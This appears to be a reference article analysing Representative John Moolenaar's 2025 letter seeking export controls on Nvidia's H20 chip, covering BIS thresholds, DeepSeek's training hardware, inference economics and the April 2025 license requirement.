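# John Moolenaar's 2025 call to restrict Nvidia H20 chip exports to China

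## US chip controls, the H20 and DeepSeek before the letter

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. On 29 January 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked national security advisor Michael Waltz to consider an export control on the chip. In April, the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to ship H20s to China. In July, the government said it would grant the licenses, and Moolenaar objected.

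An export control forbids sending a product to certain countries or users without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips, which usually require the exporter to get a license before shipping. A license requirement works as a ban only if BIS refuses the licenses. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Waltz to consider "the potential national security benefits" of a control on the H20, without using the word "ban". They asked him to do this as part of a review of export controls that President Trump had ordered nine days earlier.

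### The 2022 controls and the H800

The general rule against selling advanced AI chips to China dates from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified it mainly on military grounds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), saying that China was using advanced computing for battlefield planning, autonomous systems and nuclear weapons design, and also to surveil its own citizens. The rule applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and whose arithmetic speed (trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation) was at least 4,800. BIS would review most license applications under a presumption of denial, so the license requirement came close to a ban on these chips.

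The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so a chip that failed either one could still be sold to China. Nvidia's A100 met both, as did the H100 that was about to replace it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes what followed in the CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a new one normally takes years. They did not realize that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips and can blow them after manufacture, normally to work around defects. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips, left their computing speed unchanged, and sold them as the A800. In March 2023 it announced the H800, the equivalent version of the H100, which needed some minor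 re-engineering.

Allen, relying on reporting by The Information, wrote that the A800 and H800 performed so much like the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. Former officials told him that the government understood its mistake by December 2022. The government did not change the rule until October 2023, and over that year Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, though the total includes chips that few customers used for AI.

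### The 2023 thresholds and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links between chips, which Nvidia had used as its exit, and kept the one for arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) calls the measure total processing performance. Manufacturers already count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and on that convention the formula comes down to

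total processing performance = advertised trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could stay under the speed limit with small, fast chips and leave the customer to combine them. For chips meant for data centers, the thresholds were these:

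| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

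The H20 scores just under the threshold of 2,400. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that campaigned in April 2025 to stop the chip's export, gives its speed as 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the number of bits gives 2,368 in both cases (296 × 8 and 148 × 16), which is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the threshold.

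Nvidia advertises the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and BIS counts speed without it. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a page by Spheron, which rents out the chips, lists the speed without sparsity as 989 trillion. The H100's total processing performance is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the top threshold and 6.7 times the H20's score.

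A chip that scores between 1,600 and 2,400 still falls under the rule if its density reaches 3.2. At 2,368 points, a chip avoids the rule only if its logic dies cover more than 740 square millimeters (2,368 ÷ 3.2). The H20 presumably met that condition too, since Nvidia sold it freely. A separate rule about supercomputers still applied to chips below every threshold, and it became important in April 2025.

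BIS announced the new limits on 17 October 2023, according to Fierce Electronics. On 9 November, analysts at the consulting firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and would begin mass production within a month. According to IFP, Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024.

Nvidia had slowed the links between chips on the H800, but on the H20 it kept them fast, at up to 900 gigabytes a second, and cut computing power instead. It could also give the H20 more and faster memory than the H100 because neither rule limited memory speed. The 2022 text expressly excluded traffic between a chip and its working memory from its limit on data transfer.

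### Training, inference and memory bandwidth

Whether that memory matters depends on whether the chip is used for training or inference. Training produces an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds with training in mind, as shown by the heading over the new limits in its explanation.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the weights from memory and do about two operations with each. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does roughly one operation per byte read. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H100 can do about 295 operations and an H20 about 37. With a single user, the arithmetic units of both chips are therefore idle most of the time, and the writing speed depends on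 memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second.

The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100, and ChinaTalk's March 2025 article *Ban the H20* lists 4.0 for the H20. A model of 30 billion weights that fills 60 gigabytes fits on either chip. The H100 can read it through about 56 times a second and the H20 about 67 times, and those are also the most tokens a second each could generate for one user.

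| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The claim that the H20 is "20% faster" at inference very likely originated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). This SemiAnalysis report put the lead at over 20% before the chip had gone into mass production, and IFP took its figure from it. ChinaTalk also gives 20% more tokens a second, and a 25% shorter wait between tokens when the chip handles few requests at once.

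Whether the H20 is "20% faster at inference" than the H100 depends on how many users each chip serves at once. A chip that serves many users together reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so each added user increases the arithmetic but not the reading of weights. On the simple model above, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it beyond about 44. The crossover comes later for long conversations, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's text.

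Training speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because the chip processes many tokens in parallel and uses each weight it reads many times. The H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at this work, so a company with only H20s could need nearly seven of them to match one H100.

The 2023 thresholds were reasonably well suited to restricting training, but by early 2025 the line between training and inference had blurred. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which multiplies the tokens used per question. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and the training process reinforces what led to the good ones. Generating those attempts is inference, even though it happens during training. IFP therefore argued that inference chips had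 become critical to building frontier models as well as running them. It also cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference had grown from 10% of the use of Nvidia's chips to 40% by February 2024, before reasoning models arrived.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, an AI laboratory owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method and gives the training cost. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computing required. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

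DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 57 days with all the chips running around the clock. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The $5.576 million covers only V3's final training run, though many people read it as the price of catching up with American AI. DeepSeek wrote that the sum excludes earlier research and test runs. It is based on an assumed rental price for the chips, so it leaves out the cost of buying them, and it also excludes salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training is not included either. Allen cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on AI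 servers in all. That estimate relies on anonymous sources, and it measures something different because it includes servers that were also used for other purposes. The smaller figure is good evidence of how efficient the final run was.

DeepSeek's engineers had put much of their effort into the H800's one weakness, data transfer. They wrote their own software for moving data between machines and scheduled the work so that nearly all transfers happened while the chips were computing. Allen, following the analyst Ben Thompson, took this as strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s, since a laboratory with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this work. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023.

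On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Within a week its app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day, most of which it regained within weeks. Some in Washington called R1 a "Sputnik moment". Commentators in the United States and China concluded that export controls had failed, or that advanced AI did not need large numbers of advanced chips after all. Allen saw some merit in the first conclusion but none in the second. In CSIS's account, DeepSeek's success largely reflected the year in which the H800 was legal to export to China.

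### Moolenaar and the Select Committee

Moolenaar, a congressman from Michigan, wrote to Waltz nine days after R1 came out. He chairs the House Select Committee on China, which also goes by the name House Select Committee on the CCP, after the Chinese Communist Party. The committee works largely by investigating, publishing its findings and pressing others to act. ML Strategies reported that in April 2025 it recommended a series of steps to federal agencies and asked Nvidia for information about its customers. The committee later wrote a letter about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek, drawing on documents it had obtained.

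The House Select Committee on China cannot impose export controls. Congress gave that authority to the executive branch in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS exercises it. The committee's leaders can only request controls. On 2 January 2025, they urged Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, to put strict limits into a forthcoming rule on AI exports, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Express Support and Call For Redlines Against Doing Business* (2025). By the end of the month a new administration was in office, and they took their request about the H20 to the White House.

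## The letter of 29 January 2025 and its arguments

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) released Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter to Waltz on 30 January, the day after it was dated. The two congressmen presented their ideas about chips as suggestions for the export control review in President Trump's trade policy memorandum of 20 January. The committee published the full text with its footnotes.

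They asked Waltz to consider an export control on the H20 "and chips of similar sophistication", along with a crackdown on chips designed specifically for inference. They also wanted the review to address why updates to the rules had come so late. They asked him to consider changing federal purchasing rules to bar agencies from acquiring systems based on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, except for intelligence work and research. To keep such systems out of critical infrastructure, they suggested using Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order that allows the Commerce Department to block technology from foreign adversaries. They also asked for strict licensing of countries like Singapore unless those countries acted against shipments of chips through their territory to China.

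Their main reason for restricting Chinese AI systems was that DeepSeek's privacy policy provides for storing users' data in China. That is a good reason for an agency to avoid DeepSeek's app, but the request was broader. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so an agency can run the model on its own computers without sending anything to China. Moolenaar gave a better argument for restricting locally run models a year later, in a letter to the commerce secretary that the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published. He cited tests in which the security firm CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own machines. R1 was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

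Moolenaar's own statement in the press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), was firmer than the letter he had signed. He said the United States "must swiftly strengthen export controls on the technology behind DeepSeek's model" and should block DeepSeek from operating in the country. Krishnamoorthi called DeepSeek "deeply alarming" but did not demand a particular measure. Neither man named the H20 in his statement, and Moolenaar's phrase covers the chip only if DeepSeek used it.

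### The claim that DeepSeek used the H20

The lawmakers wrote that DeepSeek's new model "made extensive use of Nvidia's H20 chip". They cited one source for this, *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), an essay by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy at the think tank RAND. The version that Heim and Huang published on ChinaTalk does not support the claim. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek trained on H800s, and they did not include H20s among the company's other computing resources, such as 10,000 A100s and rented cloud services. They mentioned the H20 only as a chip that Chinese companies could still buy and that the US government should address. The lawmakers seem to have confused the chip Heim wanted to control with the chips DeepSeek had used.

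Heim made his view clearer a week later in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), where he and Ashley Lin argued that if the Commerce Department had stopped H800 sales sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s and found it harder. He evidently did not think DeepSeek had trained V3 on H20s.

In its own accounts of training, DeepSeek reported using only older chips. It said it used H800s for V3, but in January 2025 it did not say what hardware it used for R1. It disclosed this in September, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper. The paper contained DeepSeek's first estimate of R1's training cost, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. According to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned to reason through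 reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a smaller model, using A100s. It reported using H800s even for reinforcement learning, the part of training to which the H20 is best suited.

H20s would be more plausible for serving users, which is pure inference, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described an H800 cluster for this in December 2024. DeepSeek later wrote that all its V3 and R1 services ran on H800s, in a post that the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud reproduced in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of these services at $87,072 a day, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported in *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*. At the assumed price of $2 per H800-hour,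 that would rent an average of 1,814 chips around the clock (87,072 ÷ 48), fewer than DeepSeek had used to train V3.

DeepSeek's own statements do not prove which chips it used. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had access to large volumes of H100s obtained after the controls began, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. But Chinese companies could buy the H20 legally in 2024, so DeepSeek had much less reason to hide H20s than H100s.

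The best evidence for the lawmakers' claim appeared two days after they wrote. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. The estimate included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, which suggests that most of the remaining 30,000 were H20s. The report added that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order. It also said that the H20's larger and faster memory had made DeepSeek's inference more efficient, which contradicts DeepSeek's statement that it served its models on H800s.

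That estimate deserves some caution. Patel and colleagues said only that they believed the chip counts, and noted that DeepSeek shared the chips with its owner, High-Flyer, which used some for trading. Other sources applied the figure of 50,000 to different chips. As heise online's *DeepSeek* pointed out, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, perhaps confusing the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. Heim and Huang had written that it "reportedly" had 50,000 H800s. DeepSeek may well have owned H20s and used them for research, but nobody has published evidence that R1 depended on them.

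The Select Committee later obtained internal Nvidia records, and the passages Moolenaar described in January 2026 concern H800s. He quoted Nvidia reporting that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", and argued that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier results from a reduced chip. The quotation adds little independent confirmation, because the same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's V3 report and Nvidia's staff could have copied them. But if the records had shown extensive use of H20s, Moolenaar would have had good reason to mention it.

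The claim is therefore very likely wrong about training, including reinforcement learning, and unproven about serving. The H20 probably mattered more to companies that later ran DeepSeek's models than to DeepSeek in making them. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group and the research organization LMSYS served a DeepSeek model on 16 H20s. ChinaTalk reported that H20 orders from ByteDance and Tencent jumped after DeepSeek's releases.

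### The case for controlling inference chips

Controlling H20 exports could make sense even if DeepSeek had never used the chip. The lawmakers barely made this argument, asking for a crackdown on inference chips in half a sentence, but Heim and Huang had already explained the reasoning. They wrote that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing to run models, and had done so even before reasoning models arrived. A shortage of suitable chips limits how many people a company can serve and how much training data it can generate with its own models.

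DeepSeek used inference to produce training data for R1. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it had the model answer a large set of problems several times each and kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 examples, and DeepSeek added another 200,000, mostly on writing and factual questions. The finished set contained about 4.3 billion tokens (804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens), not counting the rejected answers. Making the set took only 5,000 chip-hours, about 3% of R1's reported total.

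Reinforcement learning itself uses far more inference. Generating the model's attempts is often the largest recurring cost, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Two experiments suggest that the H20 is useful for this work. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) found the H20 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating attempts, and the H800 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 at the training computation. In *StreamRL* (2025), researchers moved the generation work for a small model to 32 H20s in a separate data center and left the rest on H800s. Output per unit of hardware cost was 23–31% higher than with everything in one data center.

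A Chinese company with a stock of H800s from 2023 could therefore get more out of them by adding H20s. Both experiments appeared after the letter, and they support its request better than the source the lawmakers cited does.

Lin and Heim also argued that US export controls were inconsistent because they covered a component of the H20 but not the H20 itself. In December 2024 the US government restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI chips and that inference depends on. Nvidia could still ship this memory to China inside each H20.

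Venkat Somala, a former Select Committee staff member who wrote ChinaTalk's article on the H20, argued that old chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. This strengthened the case for a quick decision, since each H20 delivered before a control would remain useful for years. But it also weakens the expected benefit of a control, because Chinese companies already had many H20s, as well as A100s, A800s and H800s that could run models.

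Somala also noted that DeepSeek's models store a compressed record of each user's text, which cuts the memory needed for these records by more than 90%. Because less has to be read from memory, short and medium-length tasks depend more on arithmetic, which is the H20's weakness.

How much this matters depends on the size of the installation. V3 and its successors divide most of their weights into groups called experts, and each token uses only 8 of the 256 in a layer. Liu calculated that if 64 users are active at once, their tokens together use about 87% of the experts. The chips must then read nearly all the weights, although each expert handles only about two tokens. Liu also calculated that DeepSeek-V3.2 running on 16 H20s needs about 11 operations per byte read to generate answers. An H20 can do 74 operations per byte at 8-bit precision, so memory speed is still the limit and the H20's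 fast memory still helps.

A very large service needs more arithmetic for each weight. DeepSeek's V3 report describes units of 320 chips in which an expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at a time. At 256 tokens, two operations per token make 512 operations for each one-byte weight. An H800 can just about keep up with that, but an H20 cannot. Reading users' prompts also takes a lot of arithmetic, because the chip can process many words in parallel. The H20 was a good inference chip, but DeepSeek had technical reasons to prefer the H800s it already owned.

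### What DeepSeek proved about export controls

The lawmakers also wanted to answer people who thought DeepSeek had shown the controls to be useless or counterproductive. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which the Washington think tank Brookings published on the date of the lawmakers' letter, states that view well. It argues that DeepSeek's engineers found ways to use fewer chips because they could not simply add more, while American companies with plentiful computing had less pressure to do so. On this view, once China makes its own leading chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings added that a black market and the renting of computers abroad were already weakening the controls, and recommended investing at home over trying to hinder rivals.

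Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi replied by quoting DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in an interview that ChinaTalk published in November 2024, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." The interview appeared before V3 and R1 were released, so Liang was not taking a side in the argument about those models. His remark is good evidence that the controls were a burden, but it does not settle the dispute with Brookings, which also assumed that chips were scarce and made an argument about how engineers respond to scarcity.

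Liang also estimated that DeepSeek needed four times the computing to reach comparable results, with a factor of two coming from less efficient use of data. Heim and Huang cited this as a disadvantage in computing power, but the estimate describes the efficiency of the methods, not how many chips the company had. If Liang was right, DeepSeek still saw itself as behind in efficiency well after the controls began. V3 then narrowed or closed the gap, which is consistent with Brookings' explanation and with others.

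Lin and Heim offered a different explanation. The computing needed for a given level of AI performance had been halving about every eight months for 12 years, with or without controls, so somebody was going to train a model like V3 with less computing. Companies with more chips can also use the same savings to build stronger models. And if having little computing led to better research, they wrote, poorly funded startups would lead AI, whereas DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. This last point is strong, because High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, and DeepSeek probably learned to economize partly by running many experiments on them.

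Brookings was right about at least part of V3, however. The H800 had slow links because of the 2022 rule, so the controls evidently influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But the evidence favors Heim and Lin on whether the controls made DeepSeek better overall than it would have been with unlimited H100s, since more chips would have allowed more experiments and a larger model.

Defenders of the controls also replied that the DeepSeek case was not a test of effective controls. Heim and Huang dated the first real restrictions to October 2023, when H800 sales to China had to stop. Lin and Heim listed further failures. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced at least hundreds of thousands of chip dies for Huawei in violation of the rules. Reports of the planned restrictions on high-bandwidth memory emerged in July 2024, five months before the restrictions took effect, and Chinese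 companies used the time to stockpile. Heim and Huang expected the chip shortage to hurt Chinese companies later, when they had to replace old data centers or if new models required 100,000 chips.

This is a fair answer to anyone who judges the 2023 rule by V3, but it is a weaker defense of the policy. If controls work only when the government updates them quickly and keeps its plans quiet, its record up to January 2025 gave reason to doubt that it would do so with the next chip. Heim co-wrote both the ChinaTalk essay and the RAND commentary, and the lawmakers relied on the essay, so much of the agreement among the three comes from one analyst.

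The lawmakers drew a narrower lesson, that the government should update its controls frequently, and the H800 is good evidence for it. They wrongly called the H800 the first chip Nvidia designed to fall outside the controls, since the A800 came earlier. The error does not weaken their argument, because Nvidia had twice designed a chip that fell outside the 2022 rule.

### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

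To support stricter licensing for third countries, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi noted that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in October 2024. They acknowledged Nvidia's statement that most of the shipments went to users outside Singapore and took this as a sign of risk.

The 22% is weak evidence of diversion to China, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where it bills the customer, which need not be where the chips go. A company that buys through an office in Singapore and installs the chips in the United States adds to Singapore's share just as a smuggler supplying China does. Only records of deliveries and end users could distinguish the two. The lawmakers had other grounds for concern, since Heim and Huang mentioned credible reports of large-scale smuggling into China, but that problem involved chips such as the H100. In January 2025 Nvidia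 could ship the H20 directly to China, so nobody needed to send it through Singapore.

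## From the letter to the April 2025 license requirement

On 29 January 2025, the day before the committee released Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter, news broke that Trump administration officials were exploring restrictions on the H20. According to Bloomberg's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia’s China sales*, the talks were at a very early stage. A decision was probably "a long ways off" because the new administration had barely begun to staff the relevant departments. Biden administration staff had recommended the same restriction, but officials left office without adopting it.

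Reuters' *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia’s China sales, sources say* confirmed the talks through three sources. Lennart Heim, whose essay the lawmakers cited, told Reuters that DeepSeek "highlights" the subject and that high-level officials had discussed it for more than half a year. That puts the start in mid-2024, months before DeepSeek released V3 or R1.

The letter is dated 29 January, so Waltz may have had it when the reporters were making their calls, but neither news report mentions it. The discussion began in 2024, so the letter cannot have started it. At most, the White House learned from it that the leaders of a House committee, from both parties, would support a step that officials were already considering.

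### Pressure from Congress and a rush of orders

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, also spoke about DeepSeek at his confirmation hearing on 29 January. He said the company had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). He told Chinese companies to "stop using our tools to compete with us" and promised to be "very strong". His view counted for more than the committee's because he would oversee BIS as secretary. But he was complaining about evasion of the controls, and Chinese companies could buy the H20 legally.

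On 3 February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick, with a copy to Waltz, that the administration "should restrict" the H20 and equivalent chips (Warren and Hawley, 2025). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked Waltz only to consider a control. The senators also gave a better account of DeepSeek's hardware, naming the H800 and possibly the H100. They wanted the H20 restricted because of its use for inference, and argued that China's access to such chips would determine how fast it could use AI in its military and surveillance systems. They did not cite the House letter.

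Warren raised the chip again on 26 February in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to run BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). By then, members of both parties in both chambers had asked for action. The House letter came first, but the senators wrote to the department that would have to act.

In the first three months of 2025, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, according to The Information. IFP converted this into about 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each, enough to more than double the number of H20s in China. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in NPR's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the buyers were stockpiling because they expected export controls. Public calls for controls, including the House letter, gave them a reason to hurry, but demand for running DeepSeek's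 models was also rising, so the threat of controls explains only part of the orders.

Nvidia sold H20s in large numbers during the delay. Its financial quarter began on 27 January, two days before the date of the letter. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the license requirement stopped the sales. At IFP's price, that is about 380,000 chips in just over ten weeks.

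### The notice of 9 April

By early April the government had a control ready. Two sources told Feng and Allyn that officials had worked on it for months and could have imposed it that week. A third source partly blamed earlier delays on a staff shortage at BIS, which had lost its most senior export control expert and other senior officials in February.

On 4 April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On 9 April, NPR reported that the White House had put its plan to restrict H20 exports on hold after the dinner. One source linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centers. NPR could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump.

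That same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export H20s to China. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a filing with the US securities regulator on 15 April, so many accounts give that as the date of the decision.

NPR's story and the notice are hard to reconcile. The White House may have paused the plan after the dinner and then changed its mind, or NPR's sources may have had information that was a few days old. Alternatively, officials may have shelved plans for a published rule covering all exporters and sent Nvidia a private notice instead. The message of 14 April suggests that at least the duration of the requirement was still undecided on 9 April. None of these explanations suggests that the January letter had much influence. If the White House did waver, months of requests from Congress had not settled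 the matter.

Because the notice was private, people kept campaigning for a decision the government had already made. On 11 April ARI (2025), an advocacy group led by Brad Carson, urged Lutnick and Kessler to restrict the H20 immediately. It also argued that limiting chip exports would give the administration trade leverage after China had restricted exports of rare earths. IFP published its report on 15 April, shortly before Nvidia's disclosure.

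Warren wrote to Lutnick again about the reported pause. The Senate Banking Committee's release, *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), is dated 14 April, and the letter published by the committee (2025) is dated a day later. This time she cited Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter in a footnote, along with her own letter with Hawley. The citation is the clearest sign that anyone used the House letter in later lobbying, but Warren's letter came too late to affect the notice. She also overstated the House letter's request, writing that the legislators had urged Lutnick to "prohibit" the chip.

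### The supercomputer rule

The government said it imposed the license requirement because H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It did not mention DeepSeek. The legal basis was the supercomputer end-use rule (15 CFR 744.23), which restricts chips bound for a supercomputer in China even if they fall below every performance threshold.

The rule applies only if the chip belongs to a listed category, is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo, and is for use in a supercomputer. The H20 easily met the first condition, because one of the listed categories starts at 8 trillion operations a second and the H20 does 296 trillion. An exporter normally has to judge for itself whether the chip will be used in a supercomputer, based on what it knows about the customer. But BIS can also send the exporter an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company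 because the risk of a forbidden use is too high. To do this, BIS does not have to publish a new rule or prove that anyone has already built such a supercomputer.

IFP's report had recommended exactly this step, and after Nvidia's disclosure IFP added a note that the recommendation was no longer necessary. A letter to one company takes much less work than a regulation, which is an obvious advantage for an agency short of staff. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had not proposed this step, and their letter did not mention supercomputers.

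How many H20s make a supercomputer depends on how one counts. US rules define it as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 200 petaflops in single precision or 100 in double precision. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and single precision means calculating with 32-bit numbers. IFP put the threshold at about 2,700 H20s. In July, Moolenaar put it at about 4,550 in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). They used different speeds for the same chip:

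| Number format | H20 speed, trillion calculations per second | Chips needed for 200 petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, as used by IFP | 74 | 2,703 |
| FP32, which gives Moolenaar's figure | 44 | 4,545 |

FP32 is ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. TF32 is a format Nvidia created for AI, in which the chip takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. Moolenaar's figure therefore fits the wording of the definition better. He cited IFP for the figure, and IFP's report lists both speeds but uses only the faster one in its calculation.

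The choice between the two counts makes little difference for the $16 billion of orders. To stay below the limit, the buyers would have had to spread 1.33 million chips over at least 494 separate clusters by IFP's count, or about 293 by Moolenaar's. Companies usually prefer a few large clusters, because training works better when many chips are closely connected. Clusters at either count would also have fit within the definition's 41,600 cubic feet. IFP estimated that 2,703 H20s with their aisles would fill about 15,300 cubic feet. At the same density, 4,545 chips would fill about 25,700.

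The choice matters much more for the claim that Chinese companies had already built such machines. IFP's main example was Tencent, which appears to have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculated that training the model on fewer than 2,700 chips would have taken four to nine months, and inferred that Tencent had probably used more. With 4,545 chips, the same work would take about two and a half to five and a half months, which is plausible. Tencent's published instructions also mention H20s only for fine-tuning, the last part of training, though IFP cited an independent analysis that supported its reading. Moolenaar wrote in July that Tencent had "almost certainly" crossed the threshold, but his own figure does not justify that much confidence.

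IFP also thought that DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had probably broken the supercomputer rule. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's FP32 speed as 67 teraflops. If the H800 matches it, DeepSeek's cluster reached only about 137 petaflops. The rule gave reasonable grounds for concern about future H20 clusters, but the evidence of past violations was weak.

According to Nvidia's filing, the notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. Neither measure appears in the definition of a supercomputer. The H20 is good at inference because of its memory bandwidth, so the officials who drafted the notice were evidently worried about more than supercomputers.

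This fits the lawmakers' request for a crackdown on inference chips and is the best evidence of their influence in the text of the notice, but it is not strong evidence. Nvidia had designed the H20 to score low on arithmetic, so any rule meant to stop a near-copy had to use measures on which the H20 scored high. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had not suggested a technical measure, while IFP's plan of 17 March had proposed adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds.

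DeepSeek probably played a part in the decision, whatever the stated reason. GigaLaw's *Officials Taking Steps to Limit DeepSeek's Role in United States* summarizes reporting that placed the H20 restriction within a wider crackdown on DeepSeek and the support it got from Nvidia. Officials were also considering cutting DeepSeek off from US technology and barring Americans from its services. The lawmakers had also asked for some limits on DeepSeek's use in the United States. But R1 had alarmed Congress and the administration at the same time, so their similar proposals do not show that one led to the other.

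### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

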